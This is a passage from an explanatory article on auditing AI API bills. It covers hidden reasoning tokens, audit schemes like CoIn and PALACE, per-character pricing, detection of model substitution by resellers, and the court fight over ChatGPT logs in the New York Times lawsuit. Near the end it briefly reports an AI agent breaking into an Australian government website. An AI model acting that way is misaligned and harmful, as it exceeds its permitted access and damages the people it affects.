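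According to the same article, many companies kept using the most expensive models even after finding overcharges. They may have decided that a better model was worth an extra 5 per cent, or that switching would cost more than it saved. A company that changes models has to retest its software and often rewrite its prompts, and one that has committed to spend a set amount with a provider may have to pay that amount even if it leaves. Neither Vaudit nor Outlook Business says how many of the 60 companies had made such commitments, so it is difficult to tell how free they were to switch.

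Moving to another provider wouldn't have guaranteed an accurate bill, since Google, Amazon and Anthropic all admitted billing faults in 2026. But a company can give the same job to two providers on the same afternoon and compare the total cost. If one of them inflates its token counts by 5 per cent, its price for the finished job rises by 5 per cent, and the customer can take the cheaper offer without knowing why it is cheaper. This works best for routine jobs that both models can do well. If one model is clearly better, the customer may accept a higher bill to keep it.

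## Checking the count of hidden reasoning tokens

Comparing two providers' total costs can show a customer which is cheaper, but not whether either counted its hidden reasoning tokens correctly. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the usage record that OpenAI returned with its answer to a short problem about the speed of a ship. The record lists 2,950 output tokens. The customer paid for all of them but could read only 326, because the other 2,624 were hidden reasoning.

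OpenAI introduced this arrangement with its o1 models in September 2024. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the programmer Willison called the new "reasoning tokens" the most interesting part of the launch and repeated OpenAI's advice to budget for about 25,000 of them.

Providers are open about billing for hidden reasoning tokens. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* tells developers that they are billed for tokens they can't see, and Anthropic's *extended thinking* warns that the billed count won't match the number of tokens in the response.

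A newer version of Anthropic's guide *Extended thinking* describes one protection for customers, who can set a maximum for the whole output, including reasoning. A charge above that maximum would be plainly wrong, but customers have only the provider's number for any charge below it.

### Why providers hide the text

The fear of copying is reasonable because reasoning text makes good training material. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, let people read the reasoning of its R1 model and used R1's output to train smaller models, including one based on Meta's Llama. Wang and colleagues used reasoning from both R1 and that Llama model to build their audit.

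*Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds safety and privacy as reasons for hiding the reasoning. Someone who can read how a model decides to refuse a request may find it easier to get round the refusal, and Anthropic says it shows summaries to prevent misuse. Reasoning can also repeat private information. That matters less when the customer supplied the information, but many customers run services for other people, and an outside auditor would see the information too.

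These are reasons to hide the text, but not its token count, which providers already report. However, nobody can check the count without learning something about the text. In 2025 Anthropic tried a partial solution with Claude Opus 4. According to Sun and colleagues, the company returned the full reasoning in encrypted form, so customers had a complete copy but couldn't read it.

### CoIn: sampling a sealed record

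The same research group proposed an audit that leaves most of the text hidden. In *CoIn*, short for "Counting the Invisible" (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the provider seals a record of its reasoning and then opens small parts of it to an auditor.

The seal relies on a hash function, which turns any piece of data into a short string of fixed length. The same data always gives the same string, but changing one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody has a practical way to find two different pieces of data that give the same string.

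A hash tree extends this to a long list. The provider hashes every item, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this until one hash is left, called the root. Anyone who has the root can tell if the provider later changes an item. To check the third of eight items, the auditor needs the item itself and three hashes: those for the fourth item, the first pair and the last four items. The auditor combines them and checks that the result matches the root. For 6,000 tokens, the provider pads the list to 8,192, or $2^{13}$, and each check takes 13 hashes.

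An audit then works as follows:

1. The provider divides the reasoning into blocks of, for example, 256 tokens. Using a program that the auditor has chosen, it converts each token and each block into a list of numbers that roughly captures its meaning. These numbers form the token's fingerprint.
2. It builds a hash tree from the fingerprints and gives the auditor the root.
3. If the customer suspects a bill, they choose blocks at random, about 30 per cent of them to begin with, and a tenth of the tokens in each.
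4. The provider hands over the fingerprints of those tokens and the hashes needed to check them against the root.
5. Two small neural networks judge whether the tokens belong in their block and whether the block has anything to do with the answer.

The fourth step catches a provider that writes down too large a number. Suppose it bills for 6,000 tokens but has sealed only 4,000. A third of the positions are empty, and the chance that ten random checks all miss them is $(2/3)^{10}$, or less than 2 per cent. The fifth step is there because a provider could fill the empty positions with irrelevant text.

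Sun and colleagues report detection rates of up to 94.7 per cent. That figure is an average for the better of their two ways of combining the scores, in tests with three fake tokens for every real one, which would have quadrupled a customer's charge for reasoning. When only 10 per cent of the tokens were fake, the audit caught 40.1 per cent of cases. The researchers argue that a provider has less to gain from cheating on that scale. This is true of a single bill, but a provider could add fake tokens at that rate to every request, and 10 per cent is twice the error rate that Vaudit's customers thought worth pursuing.

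Repeating the audit helps. If each one has a 40.1 per cent chance of catching the fake tokens, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one of five audits will do so is

$$1 - 0.599^5 \approx 0.92$$

False alarms also accumulate. Real reasoning includes dead ends, and the network that compared blocks with answers wrongly rejected about 12 per cent of honest blocks. An auditor would need to know how often honest reasoning fails this check before drawing conclusions from a provider's failures.

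The procedure is lenient toward the provider. It stops as soon as the samples pass, opens another block if they don't, and flags the provider only when no blocks are left. The customer may then ask to see the original text, so a false alarm could expose text that an honest provider was trying to keep secret.

Even a successful audit reveals some of the hidden reasoning. With 256-token blocks, an honest provider exposed the fingerprints of about 38 per cent of its blocks on average, and fewer than 4 per cent of its tokens. When Sun and colleagues gave such fragments to a language model, it recovered much of the meaning but little of the wording. That may not be very reassuring to a provider worried about copying, since a competitor might care more about the method than the exact words.

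### PALACE: predicting the length

Wang and colleagues wanted to audit token counts without involving the provider in every check. Their system, PALACE, estimates how much reasoning a question should have taken. Some mine owners used to pay for coal based on an estimate of what a tub held. With PALACE, the customer makes the estimate and uses it to check the provider's count.

The provider first releases a collection of questions, answers and full reasoning. The auditor uses these to train a small language model to predict the number of reasoning tokens from a question and its answer. Closer predictions receive higher rewards during training. A prediction off by 20 per cent scores 0.8, and one off by 100 per cent or more scores zero. Separate versions handle mathematics, coding, medicine and general questions, and another program selects which one to use. If the number on a bill is too far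 from the prediction, the auditor marks the request as suspicious.

Wang and colleagues counted a guess as correct if it came within 33 per cent of the true number. One of their models, with 1.5 billion parameters, gave these results:

| Subject | Guesses within 33 per cent | Average error per request | Error in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 88.4% | 18.4% | 4.8% |
| Mathematics | 63.8% | 36.5% | 6.7% |
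| Coding | 58.4% | 48.5% | 7.8% |
| Medicine | 59.7% | 33.6% | 16.7% |

The text of the question and answer clearly helps in checking the count of hidden reasoning tokens. For mathematics, a simpler program that used only their lengths was right 27 per cent of the time.

A margin of 33 per cent is wide for checking a bill. If a request used 6,000 tokens and the provider billed 7,500, the customer would pay 25 per cent too much for the reasoning. A perfect estimate of 6,000 would still be within 33 per cent of the billed number, so the request would pass the check.

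Totals are more reliable because guesses that are too high partly cancel those that are too low. They cancelled less in medicine, which suggests that those guesses tended to err in one direction. Over many requests, PALACE might detect that a provider had doubled its counts. It probably couldn't confirm an overcharge of 5 per cent, because its own error in the total was about that size for general questions and larger for everything else.

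The auditor must also trust the collection that the provider releases. Wang and colleagues assume that someone can verify that the reasoning in it came from the provider's model. The auditor would need a new collection whenever an update changed the length of the model's reasoning. This audit and CoIn were both tested on published reasoning, so the results don't show how well either would work on bills from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

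### A statistical test for visible text

Even text the customer can read doesn't have a single correct token count. A model may write "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", but its vocabulary also allows four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus". The customer sees the same word either way. A customer who recounts the answer with the provider's published program gets the usual division, which may differ from the one the model produced.

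*Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) describes a test for whether a provider reports too many tokens for a text. The auditor sends a question, receives the answer and the reported token count, and estimates how many tokens the model would use on average to write exactly that answer. To make the estimate, the auditor has the model write the same text several times, divided into tokens in different ways, and gives more weight to the divisions the model is more likely to produce. This requires access to the model's probabilities.

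Let $E_i$ be the reported count for answer $i$ minus this average. A single difference means little, since an honest count can be above or below the average. The auditor therefore combines the differences in a running score:

$$M_i = M_{i-1}(1 + \lambda E_i), \qquad M_0 = 1$$

The score works like a gambler's money. The auditor starts with $1 and keeps betting that the next count will be too high, with $\lambda$ setting the size of the bet. If the provider is honest, the bets are fair, and the auditor should neither gain nor lose on average. In a fair game where the gambler can't go into debt, the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most one in 20. So if the auditor accuses the provider only when the score passes 20, the risk of accusing an honest provider is at most 5 per cent, however many answers the auditor examines.

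Suppose a provider adds two tokens to every answer and $\lambda$ is 0.07, the value the researchers used for a small Llama model. Ignoring natural variation, each answer multiplies the score by 1.14, and the score passes 20 after 23 answers. With one extra token per answer, it takes 45 answers. In the experiments, where the counts varied, the test caught dishonest providers within about 70 answers and flagged none of the honest ones. The providers were simulations running small models whose weights are public.

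The test also works on old bills. Customers could save the reported tokens for months before giving them to an auditor, who could still catch a provider that had since started behaving well.

But a company with a secret model would have to give the auditor access to it, and the auditor would also need the text. In the 18.9-cent request from the discussion of AI bills, the visible answer cost 1.5 cents and the hidden reasoning cost 9. Unless the provider showed the auditor the reasoning, the test could check only the charge for the visible answer.

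### When the provider supplies the evidence

In May 2026 Hoque and colleagues reported that all three audits could accept inflated counts because the provider supplied the evidence. A hash tree stops the provider from changing its record after the auditor has the root, but the record may have been false from the start. Similarly, a landlord who wrote his ledger in ink would have found it hard to alter later, but he could still have written down a false price on the day.

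British miners had a checkweigher whose figures the mine owner didn't control, and the fieldworkers who surveyed plantations in the 1930s could sometimes consult sales records. The three token audits have no equivalent source for hidden reasoning. Better statistics can make inconsistent reports easier to spot, but a provider whose false reports are consistent may still pass.

The audits could be more useful against mistakes, because a billing fault isn't designed to pass an audit. The faults that providers admitted in 2026 looked like accidents. If a software update doubled everyone's reasoning charges, PALACE would have a good chance of detecting it, and CoIn could expose a bill for more tokens than the provider had sealed. An honest company might want such a check for its own use.

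None of this research shows that a named provider has cheated. In most of it, the researchers created the false counts themselves to test whether an audit would find them. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, did test 15 real services, which they kept anonymous. They found signs of deliberately lengthened visible answers in seven, but stress that this isn't conclusive evidence against any of them.

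Newer proposals seek evidence that the provider can't simply write itself. *IMMACULATE* (2026) describes a method, much like the random audits in Townsend's model, that verifies the computation behind fewer than one request in 100,000 and reduces an honest server's output by less than 1 per cent. In *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026), Du, Feng and colleagues use secure hardware or cryptographic proofs to tie each charge, including the one for hidden reasoning, to the request that caused it.

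### Charging by the character

Another approach is to change the pricing so that a provider gains nothing by reporting a false count. In *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) point out that a provider charging per token earns twice as much if it reports "Damascus" as four tokens instead of two.

Competition could make this worse. If one company charges $15 per million tokens, a rival can advertise $12, report 25 per cent more tokens and earn the same amount from each answer. Customers who compare advertised prices will choose the rival, although comparing the cost of a finished job would show no saving.

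Providers could publish the probabilities behind each token, so that customers could challenge an unlikely division of the text into tokens. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that finding the longest division that still looks plausible is NP-hard, meaning that no known method can do it quickly in every case. But a provider can overcharge without finding the longest one. In tests with a small Llama model, set to produce more varied text than usual, a provider could overcharge by between 0.28 and 11.2 per cent while reporting only plausible divisions, depending on how wide a range of tokens the model could choose from.

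They therefore look for a way to price a text that doesn't depend on how it is divided into tokens. Assume that the price of a text is the sum of the prices of its tokens. Every single character is also a token, so a provider could report the text letter by letter. If "Damascus" cost more as eight letters than as two tokens, the provider would gain by reporting the letters. If it cost less, a provider whose model had written the letters one at a time would gain by reporting the two tokens. To remove both incentives, each token has to cost the same as the characters in it. If all characters have the same price, the bill is then proportional to the number of characters.

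To convert an existing price, the provider multiplies it by the average number of tokens per character. At $15 per million tokens and four characters per token, that gives

$$\$15 \times \frac{1}{4} = \$3.75 \text{ per million characters}$$

| Reported division of "Damascus" | Charge per token | Charge per character |
|---|---|---|
| Dam, ascus | $0.00003 | $0.00003 |
| Da, ma, s, cus | $0.00006 | $0.00003 |

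Customers could check the new charge with any word processor.

The provider's costs would still depend on tokens, so some answers would become less profitable. A text in a language that averages two characters per token takes twice as many tokens as an English text of the same length, but would sell for the same price. In the researchers' simulations with the Llama model, between 92 and 94 per cent of answers were still profitable. Most of the unprofitable ones were probably in other languages, whose speakers now pay more than English speakers for the same amount of text.

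Some might object that a provider wouldn't risk its reputation and break its own contract to bill for a few extra tokens. Artola Velasco and colleagues answer that carmakers falsified emissions data despite having a lot to lose, and that the AI market includes many small companies with less reputation to protect. The carmakers' example shows that concern for reputation doesn't always keep companies honest, but not how often it would fail to do so here. A large provider might reasonably decide that an extra 2 per cent wasn't worth the scandal, while a little-known company reselling someone else's model might decide that it was worth the risk.

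The researchers acknowledge that charging by the character doesn't stop a model from using more words than necessary. It also doesn't solve the problem of hidden reasoning. If a provider reported 24,000 hidden characters instead of 6,000 hidden tokens, the customer still couldn't count them.

The provider could charge only for the visible answer and include the average cost of reasoning in the price. In the 18.9-cent request, the visible answer and the hidden reasoning together cost 10.5 cents. For an answer of about 4,000 characters, that is $26.25 per million characters, seven times the price without reasoning. The customer could then check the whole output charge, and the provider would gain nothing by overstating the amount of reasoning. But the provider would collect the same fee even if the model did hardly any reasoning, and the customer would have no record of how much it had done.

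## Checking which model answered

A bill can be wrong even when the token count is right, because the price of each token depends on the model. Cotton buyers paid by grade as well as by weight, so a landlord could have told a cropper the true weight and still underpaid him by understating the grade. An AI provider can likewise count every token correctly but run a cheaper model than the one on the bill, which researchers call model substitution. The 18.9-cent coding request would cost more than three times as much at Claude Fable 5's prices, so billing for the wrong model can change the total far more than a small error in the count.

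### Why a cheaper model can pass

A provider can replace the model a customer requested with a smaller model, an older one, or a compressed copy of the same one. Compression usually means quantisation, which stores the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) with fewer bits. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per weight and 70 gigabytes at 8. The compressed copy's answers differ a little from the original's, often not enough to matter. Some providers say openly that they use compressed copies, but customers have a grievance when a provider doesn't tell them.

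A single answer is weak evidence of which model wrote it, because models choose their words partly at random and an honest service will answer the same question differently each time. On many tasks, a cheap model is also about as good as the one it replaces. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that anyone can download. They scored 44.6 and 42.9 per cent on a set of graduate-level science questions, so a customer who asked only questions like these would have had trouble noticing a swap. The gap was much wider on competition mathematics, where the scores were 14.4 and 3.3 per cent.

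### Comparing two piles of answers

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) treated the problem as a standard statistical one of testing whether two sets of answers could have come from the same model. One set comes from the service under test, and the other from a copy that the tester trusts, such as the weights that Meta publishes for its Llama models.

In their main experiment the prompts were 25 snippets of Wikipedia, and the model had to continue each one for up to 50 tokens. With ten answers per snippet, each pile held 250 answers. The test takes two answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they have the same token. It averages this count, $k$, over pairs within each pile and over pairs that straddle the two:

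$$D = k_{\text{ref,ref}} + k_{\text{api,api}} - 2\,k_{\text{ref,api}}$$

Suppose two answers from the same pile agree at 9 positions on average. If answers from different piles also agree at 9, then $D$ is zero. If they agree at only 7, then $D = 9 + 9 - 14 = 4$.

To find out whether 4 is a lot, the tester can shuffle the answers between the piles and recalculate $D$ many times. If the real value is higher than 95 per cent of the shuffled values, the tester rejects the idea that both piles came from one model. An honest service will fail this test about one time in 20.

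In simulations with compressed and watermarked copies, the test had a median power of 77.4 per cent when it compared tokens, meaning that it caught a typical alteration about three times in four. It caught every swap to a completely different model, except for some swaps within the Llama family, which it missed about a quarter of the time. Commercial services often return plain text rather than tokens, and the test was less sensitive to compression when it compared characters.

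Gao and colleagues then ran the test on 31 commercial endpoints from nine companies in the summer of 2024. (An endpoint is one company's service for one model.) The companies said each endpoint served one of four Llama models, but 11 endpoints failed. At the error rate the researchers chose, they would expect fewer than one failure by chance. Perplexity failed with all four models and Amazon Bedrock with three, while Microsoft's Azure, Deepinfra and Together passed every test. (The paper discloses that Liang co-founded the company behind Together.) Each test cost less than a dollar.

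A failed test shows that the answers differ from the reference, but not why. Perplexity's answers were less varied than they should have been, which could come from a setting that controls randomness. But some differences were large. The answers from Perplexity's version of the smallest Llama 3 model differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as the answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model.

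### Swapping one answer in ten

A provider can make itself much harder to catch by substituting only some of its answers. The test squares the difference between the two sources, so if a fraction $\rho$ of the answers comes from another model, the expected value of $D$ falls to

$$D_{\text{mixed}} = \rho^2 D_{\text{full}}$$

With one answer in ten, the signal is a hundredth of its full size.

*API-TAIL* (2026), a paper by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, adjusted Gao and colleagues' test to tolerate the different settings and default instructions that honest providers use with the same model. With 200 requests, the adjusted test never detected a provider that swapped 10 per cent of its answers. This was partly because of how much variety the researchers set it to accept, but *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) gives an independent reason to allow for variety, because honest providers'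 software can differ enough to make the original test raise false alarms. The same paper found that for smaller models with compressed weights, the test's detection rate was usually close to 5 per cent, no better than its rate of false accusations.

TokenRhythm's own method runs the claimed model over each answer to measure how unlikely the text is under that model. The auditor corrects for any shift across the whole batch, such as one caused by a change of settings, and counts the answers that still look very unusual. When a substitute model wrote 10 per cent of the answers, the method caught it at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 trials. It wrongly flagged honest services at most 7 per cent of the time. The hardest substitute to catch was the previous release of the same model at the same size. With 400 requests, the method caught it between 62 and 93 per cent of the time in three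 trials but never in a fourth, which used answers from the developer's own platform at its default settings.

### Unofficial resellers

OpenAI and other developers don't sell to some countries, including China and Russia, so unofficial resellers have emerged to serve customers there. Zhang and colleagues call these services shadow APIs and found 17 of them in the code behind 187 research papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. Anonymous individuals ran 15 of the 17 services, and four have since closed. A paper that reports how GPT-5 behaves may therefore describe some other model without its readers or authors knowing.

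Zhang and colleagues tested three of the services in depth, with eight models on each. They used a fingerprinting program that sends a fixed set of questions and finds the closest match in a database of known models. Of the 24 endpoints, 11 matched a different model from the one advertised.

The 11 mismatches don't all look like cheating:

| Claimed model | Closest match | Endpoints | Would the swap save money? |
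|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B, a small open model | 2 | Yes |
| GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma-2-9B | 1 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat, without the reasoning | 2 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-Chat | An earlier DeepSeek version | 1 | Unclear |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | Unclear |
| GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5-mini | The full-size version | 2 | No |

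A reseller has no obvious reason to supply GPT-5 to someone who paid for GPT-5-mini, so those two results may be mistakes by the program or the reseller. The GPT-5 matches are also puzzling, because the two endpoints scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on competition mathematics, and a model as small as GLM-4-9B should have failed most of the problems. The resellers may have been mixing models, or the fingerprint may have been wrong. In a controlled trial, it wrongly flagged 3 per cent of the endpoints that were serving the advertised model, but that trial covered only six set-ups.

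In the clearest failure, Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the real model's fingerprint at all three services but answered only about 37 per cent of a set of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84 per cent when the researchers bought it from Google. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers turned off or cut back its hidden reasoning. If so, customers got the right model with much less reasoning, and checking its identity alone would not have revealed the problem.

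Across the 24 endpoints, the researchers found no relationship between a reseller's price and how much accuracy its customers lost, although 24 is a small number for such a comparison.

### Asking for a random number

In July 2026, *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) introduced a much cheaper fingerprint. Bruckner asked models to "name a random number between 1 and 100" and recorded their answers. Models are bad at choosing randomly, and their biases differ. Claude Sonnet 5 mostly picked 47, Llama 3.3 favoured 53, and Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time.

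Bruckner used ten such requests, for colours, animals, coin flips and so on, in four languages. He put them to 165 models through OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers, for a total of $34.44. To verify an endpoint, the auditor compares its spread of answers with the spread from a trusted source. When the test is set so that both kinds of error are equally common, it rejects 7.3 per cent of genuine models and accepts the same share of impostors.

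Those rates are good for such a cheap test, but they aren't good enough to prove that a particular service substituted another model. Suppose 50 of 1,000 endpoints serve a different model from the one advertised. The test will catch about 46 of them but also flag about 69 of the other 950, so most of the endpoints it flags will be serving the right model. It is more useful for choosing which services to check with a more expensive test. It also did worse when the trusted copy ran at a different company, as the copy usually would in a real audit.

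One anomaly was Palmyra X5, which the company Writer sells as its own model. Its answers were as close to those of an open Qwen model as two halves of one model's answers typically are to each other. Bruckner presents this as a statistical finding, not an accusation.

He had to leave out models whose hidden reasoning can't be switched off, because the method needs the first word the model produces without reasoning first. A customer can't use the test on those models as it stands.

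### When only the seller has the model

All these tests compare a model with a trusted copy. Anyone with enough hardware can download a trusted copy of an open-weight model. For a closed model, the nearest thing is the developer's own service. A customer can therefore compare a reseller's GPT-5 with OpenAI's, as Zhang and colleagues did, but has nothing to compare OpenAI's with.

*From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 120 studies, concludes that statistical tests can compare a closed model's service only with its own past answers. Such a comparison would miss a compressed copy that the developer had been running since launch. If the answers did change, the cause might be an ordinary update. The comparison is most useful when the developer sells a dated version and promises not to alter it, because any real change would then break the promise. A company that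 suspected the kind of wrong routing Vaudit reported in April could have made this comparison if it had saved enough answers beforehand.

### Receipts and secure chips

To go further, the customer needs evidence from the provider. The simplest kind is a signed receipt. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) describes a design in which the provider's server hashes the request and the complete answer, then signs the two hashes together with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the provider issued that answer to that request and that nobody has altered either since. A reseller can pass on the original developer's signature along with the answer, which would expose many shadow services.

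Guan says that a receipt doesn't show which weights ran. If the signed answer includes the model's name and the token count, as answers from these services usually do, the provider can't later deny having stated them, though they may still be false. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that the receipt comes from the party under suspicion. Even so, such a receipt would have been a big improvement on what Henry Williams got from his landlords in 29 years of sharecropping.

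Secure hardware lets the customer trust the chip maker instead of the AI developer. Some chips can run a program in a sealed area that even the machine's owner can't read or change. The chip then signs a statement, called an attestation, that contains a hash of the software it loaded. The customer checks the signature with the chip maker and compares the hash with a published one. If the program that counts tokens also runs inside the sealed area, the attestation can also cover the token count on the bill.

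The overhead is modest. Zhou and colleagues cite less than 7 per cent for most requests on recent Nvidia chips, and *IMMACULATE* cites about 20 per cent from another study. But the customer has to trust the chip maker, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from sealed areas. Companies that run their models on other chips, such as Google's, also can't use Nvidia's version.

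### Checking the computation

TOPLOC, which Zhou and colleagues describe, has the provider commit to some of the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates to produce each token. It uses a hash that changes only slightly when the numbers do, so harmless rounding differences don't cause a failure. A checker runs the same text through the model the provider claims to have used and compares the results. This can reveal that the provider used a different model, a different prompt or lower precision. But the checker needs the model's weights and the full text, so customers of a closed model can't use TOPLOC.

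*IMMACULATE*, the random audit discussed earlier for hidden tokens, avoids this by having the provider do the rerun and prove the result. The provider first publishes a hash of its full-precision model. As it answers each request, it commits to the scores the model gave possible next tokens. An auditor poses as an ordinary customer, waits for the answer, and only then asks for a proof. The provider runs the full-precision model over the same tokens and proves how far the resulting scores are from the ones it committed to.

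With a 70-billion-weight Llama model, the scores differed noticeably at 0.017 per cent of steps when the provider was honest. That rose to 1.7 per cent with 8-bit weights and to 11 per cent with a much smaller Llama model. Because some honest steps differ too, the audit uses a strict threshold and misses most individual cases of compression. It makes up for this in numbers. If a provider cheats on 10 per cent of requests and each audit of a bad answer has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it, a 95 per cent chance of catching the provider takes

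$$N = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 0.10 \times 0.01)} \approx 3{,}000 \text{ audits}$$

A large provider could easily do that many, even though each audited request takes 400 to 900 times as long as a normal one. The prototype ran its proofs inside a secure area of an ordinary processor, so it still relied on a chip maker, though not on special AI chips. The researchers tested it on substitution and compression. They argue mathematically that the same check would work for inflated token counts, but did not test this.

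Song's system, FlashProve-Next, is meant to let anyone check a single answer without trusting a chip maker or seeing the weights. The provider commits in advance to its weights, number formats, hidden instructions and rule for choosing tokens. After each answer, it proves that randomly chosen pieces of the computation were correct. The proof also covers the usage figures, including the number of hidden reasoning tokens. A provider couldn't secretly add an instruction to think for longer, because that would change the hidden instructions it had committed to.

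The default settings are surprisingly tolerant: a provider could skip just under half of the computation and still pass. If exactly half of it is bad, each random check has a 1 in 2 chance of missing the problem. That seems easy to fix with 20 or 30 checks, but a dishonest provider could keep generating new proofs until it got a lucky selection. Song allows for $2^{64}$ attempts and so requires 105 checks for each of three parts of the work:

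$$2^{64} \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{105} = 2^{-41}$$

Lowering the tolerance to 10 per cent would increase the number of checks from 315 to 2,073, and each proof would take about 6.6 times as much work. Song argues that realistic cheating, such as sending a whole request to a cheaper model, affects nearly all of the computation, so even the more tolerant test would detect it.

The greater obstacle is speed. A proof with 315 checks took more than an hour for an exchange of 152 tokens, on a model with only 0.6 billion weights. A newer version with about half as many checks took seven and a half minutes on a larger graphics card. An honest provider could also fail verification by accident, because one default setting in PyTorch, a widely used AI library, rounds some numbers more coarsely than the proof allows.

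| Method | Extra cost | Who has to take part | Does it cover the bill? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed receipts | A few hashes and a signature per answer | The provider | It fixes the stated count, true or not |
| Secure hardware | Under 7% to about 20% | The provider and the chip maker | Yes, if the token counter runs inside it |
| TOPLOC | A second run of the model | The provider, and a checker with the weights and full text | Not for text the checker can't see |
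| *IMMACULATE* | Up to 1% of output, plus slow audits | The provider, and an auditor it can't recognise | In theory, but untested |
| FlashProve-Next | Minutes to an hour per answer on a tiny model | The provider; anyone can then check | Yes, including hidden reasoning |

For a closed model, even a perfect proof can't show that the provider is running the model it advertised. The published hash ties the provider to one file, but the provider chooses which file gets the advertised name. If it published the hash of a cheaper model at the start, every later proof would still pass. An outside tester could partly address this by measuring the model's abilities and publishing the scores beside the hash.

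### Whether anyone sells this

No large AI developer appears to offer paying customers a way to verify which model answered them. Song wrote in November 2026 that customers of closed models cannot do so. Zhou and colleagues rated three schemes, including TOPLOC, in which a provider proves what it served, and found that nobody had evaluated any of them on a production service. Their survey covers research papers, so it could have missed a new commercial product.

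Apple comes closest with Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests from Apple devices. It combines attestation with published copies of the software so that outsiders can check what the servers run. Apple built it to protect the privacy of its users, who don't pay by the token.

Providers face little outside pressure to go further. British mine owners had to accept a checkweigher once Parliament gave miners the right to appoint one. Zhou and colleagues compared seven groups of AI standards and regulations, including the EU's AI Act, and found none that requires a provider to let customers verify the model or the token count. Companies that host open-weight models may have the strongest commercial reason to offer proof anyway, since their customers can buy the same model from a rival and test both services against the published weights.

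## Chat and agent logs in lawsuits and incident investigations

A customer of an AI developer can log their own requests and the answers. A newspaper that suspects ChatGPT of reprinting its articles for other users has no such log. A government agency may know just as little about an AI agent that has broken into its website, unless its servers recorded the visit and someone checked the records. In 2025 and 2026, a group of newspapers and the Australian government both needed OpenAI's logs. The newspapers went to court to get them, while the Australian government learned of such a break-in from an email that OpenAI sent 83 days afterwards.

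### Why the newspapers needed other people's chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that the company had trained its models on the paper's articles without permission and that ChatGPT reproduced them in its answers. By January 2026, the case was one of 16 copyright suits grouped together in the federal court in Manhattan, according to National Law Review (2026). The plaintiffs included the Chicago Tribune and many authors.

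The Times could prompt ChatGPT and save the answers, and its complaint included some that closely matched its articles. OpenAI replied that the Times had "hacked" the model to get them, with prompts that no ordinary reader would write. The saved answers could show that ChatGPT was able to reproduce an article, but the plaintiffs needed the public's chats to find out how often it did so for the public.

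How often ChatGPT reproduces newspaper articles matters because OpenAI relies on fair use, the rule in US law that permits some copying without a licence. Courts consider, among other things, whether the copying harms the market for the original. Occasional copying would do little harm, but a newspaper could lose a lot of money if many people read its articles through ChatGPT instead of subscribing.

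### From 120 million chats to 20 million

In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI normally erased a chat within 30 days after the user deleted it. The plaintiffs feared that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall would be especially likely to delete their chats. OpenAI objected that the order made it break a promise to users who had nothing to do with the case. OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended that September.

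Nobody outside OpenAI could read the preserved chats yet, and the two sides next argued over how many OpenAI should hand over. The plaintiffs asked for 120 million and OpenAI negotiated the number down to 20 million, according to *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report on the plaintiffs' claims. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) adds that the sample was random, covered December 2022 to November 2024, and excluded business, education and API customers.

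OpenAI then offered to search the sample itself and hand over only conversations involving the plaintiffs' work. Wang refused in November 2025 and again in December. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that District Judge Sidney Stein affirmed her orders on 5 January 2026.

OpenAI had a reasonable argument about relevance. It told the court in November that 99.99 per cent of the chats had nothing to do with the case. If that was right, only about 2,000 of the 20 million were relevant. The plaintiffs could even have calculated a rate from those 2,000, since they knew the sample size. But OpenAI's offer was a bit like a landlord's offer to bring out whichever gin tickets he considered relevant, because the plaintiffs would have had to trust OpenAI's search. Much depends on what counts as a match. A search for exact quotations would miss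 an answer that paraphrased an investigation closely enough to replace it.

OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* accuses the Times of invading users' private conversations in the hope of finding some who had tried to get round its paywall. It also says that OpenAI has complied with the order. OpenAI had to de-identify the chats by removing details that could reveal who wrote them, and a protective order restricted what the plaintiffs could do with them. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that Wang found OpenAI had not shown how users' privacy was still at risk. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes Stein as agreeing that she had "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance.

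The protective order is probably a more important safeguard than de-identification. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 people, with numbers in place of their names. New York Times reporters identified one of them, a widow in Georgia, from her searches. People tell ChatGPT far more than they typed into search engines, so de-identification alone wouldn't protect all of them. The protective order helps because the ChatGPT sample went to lawyers and experts whom a judge can punish for misusing it, rather than to the public.

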